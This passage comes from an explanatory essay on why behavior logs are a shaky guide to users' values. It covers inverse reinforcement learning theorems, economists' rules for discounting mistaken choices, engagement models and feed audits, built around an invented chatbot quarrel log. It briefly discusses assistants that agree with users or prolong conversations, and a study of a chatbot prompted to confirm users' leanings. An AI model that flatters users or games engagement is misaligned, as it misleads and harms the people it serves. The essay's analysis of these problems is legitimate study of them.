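The last row draws on studies cited by Jeon and colleagues, which found that people reward and punish a robot based on how well it does relative to their expectations. If the same is true of chatbots, thumbs-down ratings could rise simply because users have come to expect more.

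The middle column is largely guesswork. If the woman copies a draft that takes her side, she may only have preferred it to writing her own. A developer who assumes that she also turned down a draft questioning her side will wrongly take the copy as a preference for agreement. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that an observer can get an implicit set of options wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan in which such errors were sometimes catastrophic for the inference.

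The scheme can also combine several kinds of behavior. Each gets its own β, and the observer multiplies the probabilities. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were most informative at first, when the system knew little, and comparisons became more useful later. But multiplying assumes that the acts are independent once the person's values are fixed. If the woman copies a draft and gives it a thumbs-up out of the same feeling of relief, the calculation counts her relief twice.

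### What the quarrel log can establish

In the invented log, 60% of people continued the conversation after the agreeing reply and 45% after the questioning one. Assume that each person chose between continuing and leaving, that they were Boltzmann-rational, and that leaving was worth the same to them in both groups. The odds of continuing were 60 to 40, or 1.5, in the first group and 45 to 55, or about 0.82, in the second. The logarithms of these odds are 0.41 and −0.20, so the difference is about 0.61 in favor of the agreeing reply. Under the formula, this difference is a product:

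0.61 = β × (value of continuing after the agreeing reply − value of continuing after the questioning reply)

The difference in value is 0.61 if β is 1, 6.1 if β is 0.1, and 0.061 if β is 10. The same log therefore fits both people who care a lot about the difference but choose almost at random and people who hardly care but choose very carefully. With 5,000 people in each group, the product of β and the difference could lie anywhere between about 0.53 and 0.69 because of sampling error. A larger log would narrow this range but wouldn't separate the two factors.

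A developer who only wants to rank the replies can ignore this as long as β is positive. Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), proved more generally that an observer who uses the wrong β for a Boltzmann-rational person still ranks policies in the right order. The size of β matters once a developer has to weigh the result against something else, such as the answers people gave a week later, which favored the questioning reply by 0.74 on the same scale. We can't subtract one figure from the other because each includes its own β, so a developer would first have to calibrate the log against what people endorse.

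Even the positive sign of β is an assumption. If β were −1, people would tend to choose what was worse for them, and the same 0.61 would mean that continuing was worth more after the questioning reply.

### Why a policy doesn't determine goals

Armstrong and Mindermann show that this is a general problem. They assume the observer knows a person's entire policy, meaning exactly what she would do in every situation, which is far more than any log contains. They describe the person as a pair made up of a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which is the procedure that turns her wants into actions, including all her biases. A pair is a possible explanation if the planner, given the reward function, produces exactly the policy the observer sees.

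Their first theorem is that any reward function can be part of a possible explanation. The proof pairs the reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed policy. More data can't help, since the observer already knows the whole policy. No course of action is safe either, because whatever a system does on the person's behalf, she might have a reward function for which the loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

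The obvious reply is to choose the simplest explanation. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists cope by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work for goals. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. Every possible explanation has to contain enough information to produce the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum, because each adds very little to the policy:

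- The person wants nothing, and her planner produces the policy anyway.
- She wants only to do exactly what she does at each moment, and she succeeds perfectly.
- She wants only to avoid doing what she does, and she fails perfectly.

A sensible explanation is longer because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much they will pay for something. Besides including this bias, the explanation has to specify how strong it is in this person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People disagree about what counts as a mistake, and the same person can change her mind about it.

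This last part of the argument is informal, and Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture. The result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program. But a related result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse both the reward function and the planner, the policy stays the same and the program hardly gets longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish someone who pursues a goal well from someone who pursues the opposite goal badly.

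Opposite goals can also lead a competent person to the same action. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. Most people would try to find out which by watching her play other hands, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this relies on many assumptions about people.

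### Three readings of the same users

Nobody would train an assistant on the theory that its users want nothing. The practical difficulty is that several sensible explanations remain after we discard the absurd ones. These three all produce the continuation rates in the quarrel log (the figures are invented):

| Reading | After the agreeing reply | After the questioning reply | Reply that people value more |
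|---|---|---|---|
| They value agreement | 60% choose to continue | 45% choose to continue | Agreeing |
| They continue from habit | 27% carry on without deciding, and 45% of the rest choose to continue | 45% choose to continue | Neither |
| They lapse under stress | 80% of the upset half and 40% of the calm half continue | 40% of the upset half and 50% of the calm half continue | Questioning |

In the second reading, the agreeing reply gives people no reason to stop and think, so some keep typing. In the third, people want their account questioned, and they act on that when calm but accept comfort instead when upset. A developer should train the assistant to agree more under the first reading and less under the third. The second gives no reason to change anything.

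More data can help somewhat. If the developer made people wait ten seconds before typing and the gap between the replies shrank, habit would become a more likely explanation. The developer might also identify upset users from the wording of their prompts and check whether they behave differently from the rest. If they did, as in the third reading, we would know that upset people seek agreement and calm people don't, but not which group's choices better reflect what people value. Someone could reasonably argue that upset people value comfort, and that calm people underestimate how much they will want it when they are upset.

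Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premises normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which goals people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behavior. These beliefs can't come from observation alone. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and share many of them, which is why they often agree about what someone was trying to do. Economists' rules for setting some choices aside are also normative assumptions. A developer who trains on continuation rates has made one too, in effect adopting the first reading.

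### When the model of people is wrong

In practice, developers choose a model of how people decide and accept that it is wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* says it is well known that the standard models don't fit most applications. The question is how much a wrong model distorts the goals a system infers.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The right explanation is that students underestimate how long papers take. An observer who instead assumes that the student overvalues short-term rewards might infer that he enjoys writing late into the night. An AI system that drew this conclusion might delete his draft so that he could enjoy writing it again.

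Simulations suggest that such errors do a lot of harm. *Human irrationality* (2021) used randomly generated decision problems and a driving task to compare observers who knew how a simulated person was irrational with observers who always assumed Boltzmann-rationality. The loss from using the wrong model was much greater than the differences between kinds of irrationality. In one example, a simulated walker who can see only a few steps ahead heads for a nearby reward instead of a distant one. An observer who assumes she can see the whole map concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one. A developer could make the same mistake about a user who chooses the reply that feels best tonight without thinking about the next day.

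Skalse and Abate find that an observer whose model of behavior is only slightly wrong usually cannot be sure of inferring a reward function close to the true one. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they are opposites. For the Boltzmann model and any other model in which behavior changes smoothly with reward, an arbitrarily small error about behavior can lead to a reward function that is almost the opposite of the true one. This happens because people who barely care about a choice behave almost alike even when their preferences are opposite, as when one person picks A 51% of the time and another picks it 49% of the time.

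A wrong discount rate can do similar damage. Suppose an observer assumes that a person values a reward one step later at 0.90 of its present value, when the true figure is 0.91. A reward function might give 900 for entering a certain situation and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount of 0.90, the penalty is worth 900 at the time of entry, so the two cancel out and have no effect on behavior, and the observer can't rule them out. With a discount of 0.91, they leave a loss of 10. If both amounts are multiplied by 1,000, the loss is 10,000, which could outweigh everything the person cares about. Skalse and Abate prove that even the smallest error in the discount can put the inferred reward function at a distance of 0.5 from the true one, which makes the two almost unrelated. Errors about how actions lead to outcomes have the same effect.

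Hong, Bhatia and Dragan had earlier reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They also found that a tiny bias can cause a huge error in the inferred reward, but they had to construct the bias to affect exactly the actions in the data. They then proved that the expected error stays within a fixed multiple of the error in the model of the person if two conditions hold. The first is that the data point to a single best reward function. The second is strong log-concavity, which roughly means that raising the value of an option never makes a person less inclined to choose it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate got better.

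Hong and colleagues tested this on simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, and then on data from ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and tried to infer from its behavior where the pad was. They started with a model of a near-perfect player, and as they gradually made it more like the real players, the estimate of the pad's position kept improving. They saw no sign that a small modeling error caused a large mistake.

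Skalse and Abate object that real data rarely determine a single reward function, and that it is unclear when log-concavity holds. They also reject Hong and colleagues' error measure, the squared distance between the numbers that define two reward functions. By that measure, a reward function and its opposite are close if the numbers defining them are small.

The two papers differ mainly in how many reward functions they allow. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the observer had to find a single number, such as the position of the pad, so there was no room for rewards that cancel out. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, and acknowledge that excluding some could avoid part of the problem if the true one remained. A reward model for an assistant is much closer to Skalse and Abate's case because it has to score any reply to any prompt. Their theorems describe what could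 happen rather than what usually does. Still, a developer can't count on a slightly better model of users to give a slightly better estimate of their values, and has reason to follow Skalse and Abate's advice to examine learned reward functions carefully and consider combining behavior with other data.

### Learning how people err

Instead of assuming a bias, a system could try to learn it. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated people who walked around small grids where some squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of the walkers were short-sighted, some overconfident or underconfident, and some gave in to temptations along the way. In one version, the system first watched walkers whose goals it knew, learned how they turned goals into moves, and used this to infer the goals of others. In another version it knew no goals and had to learn the goals and the planner together. The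 researchers then checked how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the goals that the system had inferred:

| What the system assumed or learned | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that walkers were optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed that walkers were Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from walkers with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learned planner and goals together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
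| Learned planner and goals together, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect the last two rows. A system can correct for people's biases if it starts by assuming that they are fairly good at getting what they want, but it learns almost nothing without that assumption.

The learned planners were neural networks, which only approximate good planning. A system with an exact planner that assumed the walkers acted optimally outperformed them for five of the six kinds of walker that made no random errors, getting at least 96%. For some walkers that did make random errors, it got as little as 9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the losses from approximation outweighed the benefit of learning biases, though this may change as planners improve.

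A developer applying this method to a log can find tasks where the user's goal is clear, such as cutting a letter to 200 words, and see how people go about them. But the method assumes that people plan in the same way across tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different areas. How someone shortens a letter may reveal very little about how she behaves after a quarrel.

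### Inferring motives with language models

Language models are trained on much of what people have written about each other's motives, so they may have learned many shared normative assumptions. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to infer why people do things. The system turns screenshots of a person's computer into factual observations. A language model then groups observations that seem to share a motive or conflict with each other, and writes an "insight" about each group. One observation can support several insights. The model repeats the process on each day's insights to find longer-lasting patterns. For one participant, it linked checking Instagram likes, competitive programming rankings and other people's salaries, and inferred that he judged himself by outside measures.

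Nine people recorded their screens for at least four days and rated statements about themselves from −3 to 3. The insights averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who they were, compared with −0.37 for statements from an existing system that mostly records facts and preferences. The insights scored slightly lower for accuracy (1.30 compared with 1.72), a difference that could be due to chance. In a second study, 12 other people rated actions that an AI agent proposed to take for them. Actions based on the insights scored 4.60 out of 7 for addressing underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for actions based only on the task. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

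These ratings are encouraging, and they test something that a log of clicks can't. But the participants themselves judged how accurate the insights were, and people can find a description of their motives convincing even when it isn't true. One said that a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion, which shows how persuasive the insights were.

The system detected that one participant's cooking with friends competed with his research, and treated this as a problem. He agreed that the two competed but not that anything was wrong. The system had observed his behavior correctly but misjudged which activity represented what he valued. Another participant found some of the system's insights about her skewed because it had observed her only during spring break.

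Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested more directly whether language models interpret choices in terms of values. They showed a model a user's choices, in which a value always came with a superficial feature. For example, the user might always prefer a legal assistant that avoids harming people and adapts its manner to the user over one that corrects its past errors and never changes its manner. The test question then swapped the features, so the model had to predict whether the user would choose a harm-avoiding assistant that never changes its manner or an error-correcting one that adapts.

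Across nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, predictions followed the value only 30% of the time and the superficial feature 70% of the time. Showing the models 40 examples instead of five made almost no difference. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the rate of following the value to 25%, and telling them to go by the underlying value raised it only to 33%. The rate also varied by value, from well below average for keeping promises to 51% for respecting tradition. The models were released in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

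The user's past choices in this test fit both explanations perfectly, so any prediction depends on the model's own assumptions about what people care about, and a low score isn't exactly a wrong answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-based choice isn't always reasonable, and that real choices rarely confound a value and a feature so completely. They didn't measure how people do on the same task. In one check, people correctly predicted 91% of a user's choices, but the researchers had told them which value the user held. The models also did well when they were told which values the options represented, which suggests that they had difficulty working out the value from the choices.

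The quarrel log could easily contain the same confusion. Replies that agree with people are probably also warmer, so a system trained on continuation rates might learn to be warm, to agree, or both. The developer could test whether warmth or agreement keeps people in the conversation by sending some people a warm reply that questions their account and others a cool reply that agrees with it. To find out whether people value what keeps them there, the developer would still need a normative assumption or evidence from outside the log.

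## Deciding which choices to discount

A developer who suspects that some choices in a log misrepresent what people value can try to identify those choices and give them less weight. Economists have several rules for doing this, developed mostly by studying savings and shopping. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that every such rule relies on an assumption that doesn't come from the behavior itself, but some of these assumptions are much easier to check than others.

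### Warning signs in a record

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) contrasts revealed preferences with what it calls normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. The two are more likely to differ when people accept a default instead of choosing, when the options are complicated or unfamiliar, when marketing has influenced the choice, and when its benefits and drawbacks come at different times.

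People often come to understand their options through practice. Beshears and colleagues cite a study in which new credit card holders paid four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and in which paying a fee made someone a third less likely to pay it again the next month. The newcomers were paying late by mistake rather than choosing to pay for extra time. By the same reasoning, what a person does in her hundredth conversation with an assistant is usually better evidence of her values than what she does in her first. But practice only helps when people find out how their choices turned out, and the woman in the quarrel conversation never learns how her partner would have answered a different message.

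People also need to know of an alternative. At four companies that Beshears and colleagues discuss, 25% to 43% of new employees had joined the retirement plan after six months when they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% when the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. *Large Language Models ... Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) defines considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. By that standard, copying the only draft on the screen and staying on a service because all one's friends use it are both weak evidence of a person's values.

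Timing can reverse a choice even when the person understands everything. Beshears and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which people give half weight to anything later than the present. Suppose that reading a questioning reply would cause the woman 4 units of discomfort tonight and bring her 6 units of benefit tomorrow. If she decides a week ahead, she halves both numbers and gets −2 + 3 = 1, so she wants the questioning reply. If she decides tonight, she halves only the benefit and gets −4 + 3 = −1, so she doesn't want it. We can't tell from her choices alone which decision to respect.

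### When a default reverses a choice

People also choose differently when something irrelevant about the presentation changes. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose ranking one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Their method compares choices across frames, which are features of the situation, such as the order of a list or a default, that can affect a choice without affecting how good the result is for the person. An analyst can exclude some frames with good reason, but the choices have to agree across all the others.

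Suppose an assistant offers three tones: supportive, questioning and humorous. A user keeps the supportive or questioning tone, whichever is the default, and never picks the humorous one. The rule ranks the supportive and questioning tones above the humorous one but does not rank them against each other. Bernheim and Rangel prove that such rankings never contain cycles. They also prove that no other rule settles more comparisons without overruling some choice that the analyst has admitted as evidence.

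The next example, also invented, has many users and only the first two tones. A developer randomly gives some users the supportive tone by default, and 80% keep it. Others get the questioning tone by default, and 75% keep it. A third group has to pick a tone before starting, and 58% pick questioning.

| Rule | Choices it relies on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count every choice | All of them | 80% want support if support is the default, and 25% if it isn't |
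| Prefer active decisions | Those of the group that had to pick | 58% want questioning |
| Require agreement across both defaults | Those that would be the same under either default | 25% want support, 20% want questioning, and 55% have no ranking |

The last row assumes that nobody would reject both defaults. The 20% who switched away from support would then have kept questioning if it had been the default, and the 25% who switched to support would have kept support if they had started with it. The other 55% take whichever tone they get. Adding the third group's choices as another frame couldn't rank the tones for any more people, because an extra frame only adds chances for a person's choices to conflict.

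Beshears and colleagues favor active decisions when inertia is the problem. When one firm required new employees to decide about the retirement plan within 30 days, about 95% did so, and enrollment was between the rates under the two defaults. But *Nudging to donate organs* considers people who accept defaults because they take them for expert recommendations. Some may have no preference of their own, while others may truly want whatever the expert recommends. Requiring a choice would produce answers from the first group that don't reflect any settled preference, and would withhold from the second group the advice they wanted to follow.

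### Identifying mistakes

Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst exclude choices made in a situation if there is evidence that people in it misperceived their options. If someone chooses differently when part of the information is in writing, and we learn that the room was dark, we can ignore that choice because they may not have been able to read it. Bernheim and Rangel reject the simpler rule of going with whatever a person chooses most often, because the result would depend on how we count situations, and an unusual situation might be the only one in which the person understood the information.

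Bernheim later revised the method in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016). He points out that economists often define mistakes as choices that go against a person's true preferences, and then infer those preferences from the remaining choices. To avoid this circularity, before calling a choice a mistake he requires evidence that the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, and that she chooses differently when she understands them.

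Bernheim illustrates the test with two investments. One grows $10 at 6% a day, compounded daily for 15 days, and the other pays $24 after 15 days. The two are worth practically the same, so someone who would pay different amounts for them is responding to the description. That alone doesn't prove a mistake, but if she also fails a quiz on compound interest, the analyst can discount her offer for the first investment and rely on her offer for the second. When Bernheim and two colleagues used this approach to evaluate a course on compound interest, they found that the course improved people's knowledge and moved their offers in the right direction on average, but did not improve their decisions overall, because people had responded to its motivational parts whether or not their offers needed to change.

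A developer could apply the same test to the quarrel log by telling some users that a draft relies entirely on their account, then asking all users what they thought the draft was based on. If people copied the draft less often with the notice, and those without it often believed that the assistant had weighed both sides, the developer would have good reason to discount copies made without the notice. A drop in copying alone wouldn't be enough, since the notice might just have made people feel guilty.

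### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

People regret many choices that they understood when they made them. In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest would have preferred the host to take it away.

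Their model describes someone scrolling through a feed as two decision-makers. After each item, an impulsive self reacts first. With probability p the item appeals to it, and she moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise a deliberate self decides. The deliberate self gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and gives up W by not doing something else. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest it gains nothing more, but it can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This gives two formulas for an average session:

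items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net value = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items that the deliberate self wanted and the second covers the rest. If the net value would be negative, she doesn't open the feed at all. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
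| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| As hard to put down as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the last two rows, the average session is the same length, but one feed is worth nothing to her and the other is worth twice as much as the original. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only p, the setting that produces the longest sessions always gives her a net value of zero. If p rises any further, she stops using the feed, so engagement climbs steadily and then collapses. When the items that are hardest to put down are also more enjoyable, engagement and value rise together at first and then diverge.

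The platform in this model aims to make its users happy but still harms them, because it assumes that longer sessions are better. An assistant that ended every reply by offering to make the message firmer could do the same. The conversation would get longer whether the offer was useful or just kept people typing after they had what they needed. Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that they take the deliberate self's perspective, but their model does not establish that this self's preferences are the real ones.

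### Predicting behavior and inferring mental states

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that the same mistake occurs wherever developers train an algorithm to predict behavior when they want to know about a mental state. A recommender system predicts clicks, but its developers want to know what people prefer. An algorithm that replaces a radiologist predicts the diagnoses radiologists make in the moment, but its developers want the radiologists' considered judgment. If radiologists miss certain tumors when they are tired, an algorithm that predicts their diagnoses perfectly will miss the same tumors, and testing how well it predicts diagnoses won't reveal the error.

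Another example in the paper is a "smart" pantry that watches what its owner eats and keeps the kitchen stocked. If she eats cookies whenever they are within reach, a pantry that predicts this correctly will keep buying them. The paper's alternative is to infer people's mental states from their behavior, using what psychologists know about how one leads to the other. Inverse reinforcement learning takes this approach, and it has the same difficulty, because the mental state it infers depends on the model of the person. Still, the argument is a practical reason for developers to collect different data, since a second reading by a rested radiologist would be more useful than another thousand readings by tired ones.

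*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tests the related prediction that algorithms will be more biased when they learn from snap decisions, because people tend to show more prejudice in those than in slow ones. A lab experiment supported the prediction, and the researchers then audited two Facebook algorithms in the United States and India. The News Feed learns from reactions to friends' posts, which are mostly quick, while People You May Know learns from decisions about whom to add as a friend, which take more thought. In the News Feed, white users were less likely to see posts by their Black friends, and Muslim users were less likely to see posts by their Hindu friends. The researchers detected no such bias in the friend suggestions.

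The two Facebook algorithms differ in many ways besides the speed of the choices behind them, so the audit alone couldn't show that speed mattered, but the lab experiment makes this more plausible. A developer might therefore give more weight to a message that took someone two minutes to write than to a quick press of the regenerate button. But slower choices aren't always better guides. Bernheim and Rangel note that people may understand their needs best when those needs are immediate and concrete. Someone who immediately rejects a draft because it sounds nothing like her is probably judging it correctly.

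### How much use comes from self-control problems

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) measured self-control problems directly in *Digital Addiction*, an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. Some participants got an app that let them set daily limits for the following days on their use of social media and other apps. Someone with no self-control problem would have little use for such limits, but people who could set them spent 22 fewer minutes a day (16%) on the apps in the study.

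The researchers also paid some participants $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use over about three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit. The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

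The experiment is good evidence that people want to use their phones less than they do, because participants chose the limits themselves. The 31% figure depends more on the model's assumption that people lapse when what they do in the moment departs from what they want for their future selves. It is also an average, so a developer can't use it to decide which hours in a log to ignore.

### The objection that there is no inner self

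The two-selves model and the 31% estimate both assume that one set of preferences is really the person's own. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that behavioral economists often picture a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. In this picture, the inner agent has consistent preferences, the shell distorts them as they become choices, and the economist's job is to remove the distortions. Infante and colleagues object that psychology gives us no reason to believe the inner agent exists.

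Their example is a cafeteria customer who takes whichever dessert is at the front of the counter, cake or fruit. Even with perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control, he might still want the cake more when it was in front of him. That would not be an error of fact or logic, and no amount of reasoning would tell him which dessert he preferred regardless of its position, so there may be no corrected preference to discover.

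Studying people's biases more closely can't answer this objection. *Debiasing or regularisation?* notes that the older economic theory required preferences to be complete, consistent and independent of context, and that people's choices systematically violate the last two requirements. *Be Happy* adds that the more biases researchers find, the harder it becomes to infer people's supposed underlying preferences from their choices. In the two-tone example, the 55% who accept either default may have no underlying preference.

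Bernheim largely agrees. He thinks people usually work out how much they want something only when they have to choose or answer a question, and may weigh things differently each time. He also gives his own example of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, in which two economists agree that people consider two quantities when choosing, but disagree about which one measures benefit and which measures how noticeable an option is. Both economists make the same predictions.

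The two selves in Kleinberg and colleagues' model can also be redescribed. We could say that the impulsive self knows how to enjoy an evening and the deliberate self is an anxious supervisor, and the user would still view the same number of items. Bernheim makes a similar point about economists who always side with the self that plans ahead. He says that people on their deathbeds tend to regret working too much, and he wonders whether successful workaholics simply think everyone should be more like them.

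### Who decides what was a mistake

If the facts don't settle which preferences are a person's own, whoever discounts her choices may be imposing their own values on her. Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) present this worry in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* through an invented meeting at a technology company. When others at the meeting suggest steering people from cat videos toward poetry, one executive asks what gives a group of college-educated people in Silicon Valley the right to decide. *Be Happy* reports another concern, that people already manage their own weaknesses, for instance by keeping ice cream out of the house, and that correcting for those weaknesses takes away the chance to learn.

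Both concerns are more serious for training data than for a cafeteria counter. Users can't see that a developer has left out some of their choices, whereas a cafeteria customer can see where the cake is. A company also has an interest in which choices it classifies as mistakes, and could decide, for example, that people who turn off a profitable feature haven't understood it.

Counting every choice equally is also a value judgment, though developers sometimes propose it as a way to avoid imposing values. It gives a copy made in anger the same weight as a careful edit. In the example with the two tones, the developer's choice of default would lead, under equal counting, to a report that 80% of users want support. No method is neutral, but that doesn't justify any particular way of discounting choices.

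Bernheim and Rangel's rule does better against both objections, because it overrules none of the choices it admits and doesn't need an inner self. But it often gives no answer, and the developer still has to choose a default for the 55%. Beshears and colleagues similarly suggest that governments should give advice only when several measures of people's interests agree and people are free to ignore it. When the rule gives no answer, a developer could explain the two tones and let each person pick.

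Bernheim's proposal to discount only choices based on misunderstandings is also sound. The developer needs to show that a person had the facts wrong, which is possible even if her preferences are inconsistent. But every conversation in which someone knew exactly what she was asking for and would rather not have asked would still count as evidence of her values.

The remaining option is to let people say which of their own choices were mistakes. In a dialogue by Lyngs and colleagues, one character proposes showing users a timeline of their past activity and asking them to rate how well each item matches what their ideal self would do. The system would then learn to minimize regret. Another character answers that regret is an imperfect guide, because people imagine that the life they didn't choose would have been better, when they might have regretted it more.

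Bernheim and Rangel identify a deeper problem with asking someone whether she stands by a choice she made in the moment or a conflicting one she made in advance. She has to answer outside the moment, which favors the choice she made in advance. Asking her how much weight that answer should get raises the same problem again. The problem also applies to the limits that people set in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment. Letting people judge their own choices therefore largely answers the objection that the developer is imposing values, but it doesn't show that the judging self is the real one.

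What people say about their mistakes is more useful when they give reasons. Bernheim compares two people who open a box of pears. One wishes she had picked the apples, and she may only have changed her mind. The other says she forgot that the box contained pears, so she has identified an error. Suppose the woman in the quarrel conversation marks her copied draft as a mistake because she thought it included her apology. The developer can check the text and discount the copy if the apology is missing. If she says only that she wishes she hadn't sent it, the developer has two conflicting judgments from the same person, and this section gives no rule for choosing between them.

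She could also ask the assistant one morning to question her version of events whenever she writes about her partner late at night, and she could cancel the request later. A developer can let the assistant follow her request without training the model to assume that everyone who copies a draft that agrees with them late at night has made a mistake.

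## Measuring the gap between what users do and what they endorse

A developer who relies on people to judge their own choices needs to find out how often those judgments differ from what the log suggests. Researchers have compared the two on social media feeds and, more recently, with chatbots. They have asked different questions at different moments, and what each study shows about endorsement depends largely on what was asked and when.

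### How to measure the gap

A developer could randomly sample logged events, including conversations in which the user gave no reaction, and ask those users whether, looking back, each reply was the help they wanted. The developer could then compare a ranking of the replies based on these answers with one based on the users' behavior. Both rankings should come from the same people. Otherwise, a difference between people who click and people who answer surveys could be mistaken for a conflict between what each person does and what they endorse.

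The developer should randomly assign users to get the question after an hour, a day or a month. Asking each person several times would require fewer people, but they might repeat their first answer. If approval of agreeing replies falls as the delay grows, people may have calmed down, or they may have found out how their partners reacted. The developer can check which by also asking whether they sent the message and what happened.

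Researchers should also assign replies to users at random. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment with two versions of a chatbot. Their instructions were identical, except that one version was encouraged to help people feel confident in whatever they were already leaning toward. Such a narrow change makes it easier to attribute a difference in ratings to agreement, although a chatbot that encourages people may also sound warmer.

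Some disagreement between behavior and later answers is noise. Suppose people choose between two replies and later say which one they wanted. Their answers match their choices 70% of the time, and when asked again, they repeat their answer 82% of the time. If their errors are random, each answer is wrong about 10% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If the choices were just as reliable, they would match the answers 82% of the time, so a 70% match would suggest a real gap. If the choices were wrong 25% of the time, however, careless clicking could explain the whole difference, because the match would be 70% even if choices and answers reflected the same preference (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70). A reversal, in which most people choose one reply and most later say they wanted the other, is much harder to explain by random errors.

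A reversal shows that people don't endorse what they chose if they reject it once they are informed and have had time to consider it. But it may show only that they want different things at different moments, such as comfort at night and candor in the morning. Evidence that a reply did harm also doesn't establish that the user would reject it, since people sometimes approve of things that harm them or someone else.

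### What people want from their feeds

In 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm favored tweets a user was likely to engage with, such as by replying or lingering. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people wanted the tweets the algorithm picked. The researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Each user saw all of these in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

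On average, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary). But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than political tweets from the accounts they followed. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier, and its selection as a whole left people feeling worse about the other political side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm. So time spent matched users' stated preferences for tweets in general but conflicted with them for political tweets.

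A difference of 0.18 standard deviations is small. Twitter also measured time on the site in separate experiments, so we can't tell whether the same people lingered on tweets they didn't want. Users answered questions about roughly 20 tweets in a row, without time to reflect or to learn whether a tweet was true. The audit is good evidence that engagement is a poor guide to which political tweets people say they want, but it doesn't show what they would endorse.

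Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed for each user, made up of the ten tweets that user had rated highest. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But almost all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and almost all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed.

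The Facebook audit described earlier found bias against other racial and religious groups only where the algorithm learned from quick reactions. Milli and colleagues suggest that favoring one's own side in politics may be partly deliberate. If so, a developer who replaces clicks with survey answers will keep some preferences that others would call biases. However, the simulated feed could draw on only about 20 tweets, half of them chosen for engagement, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side.

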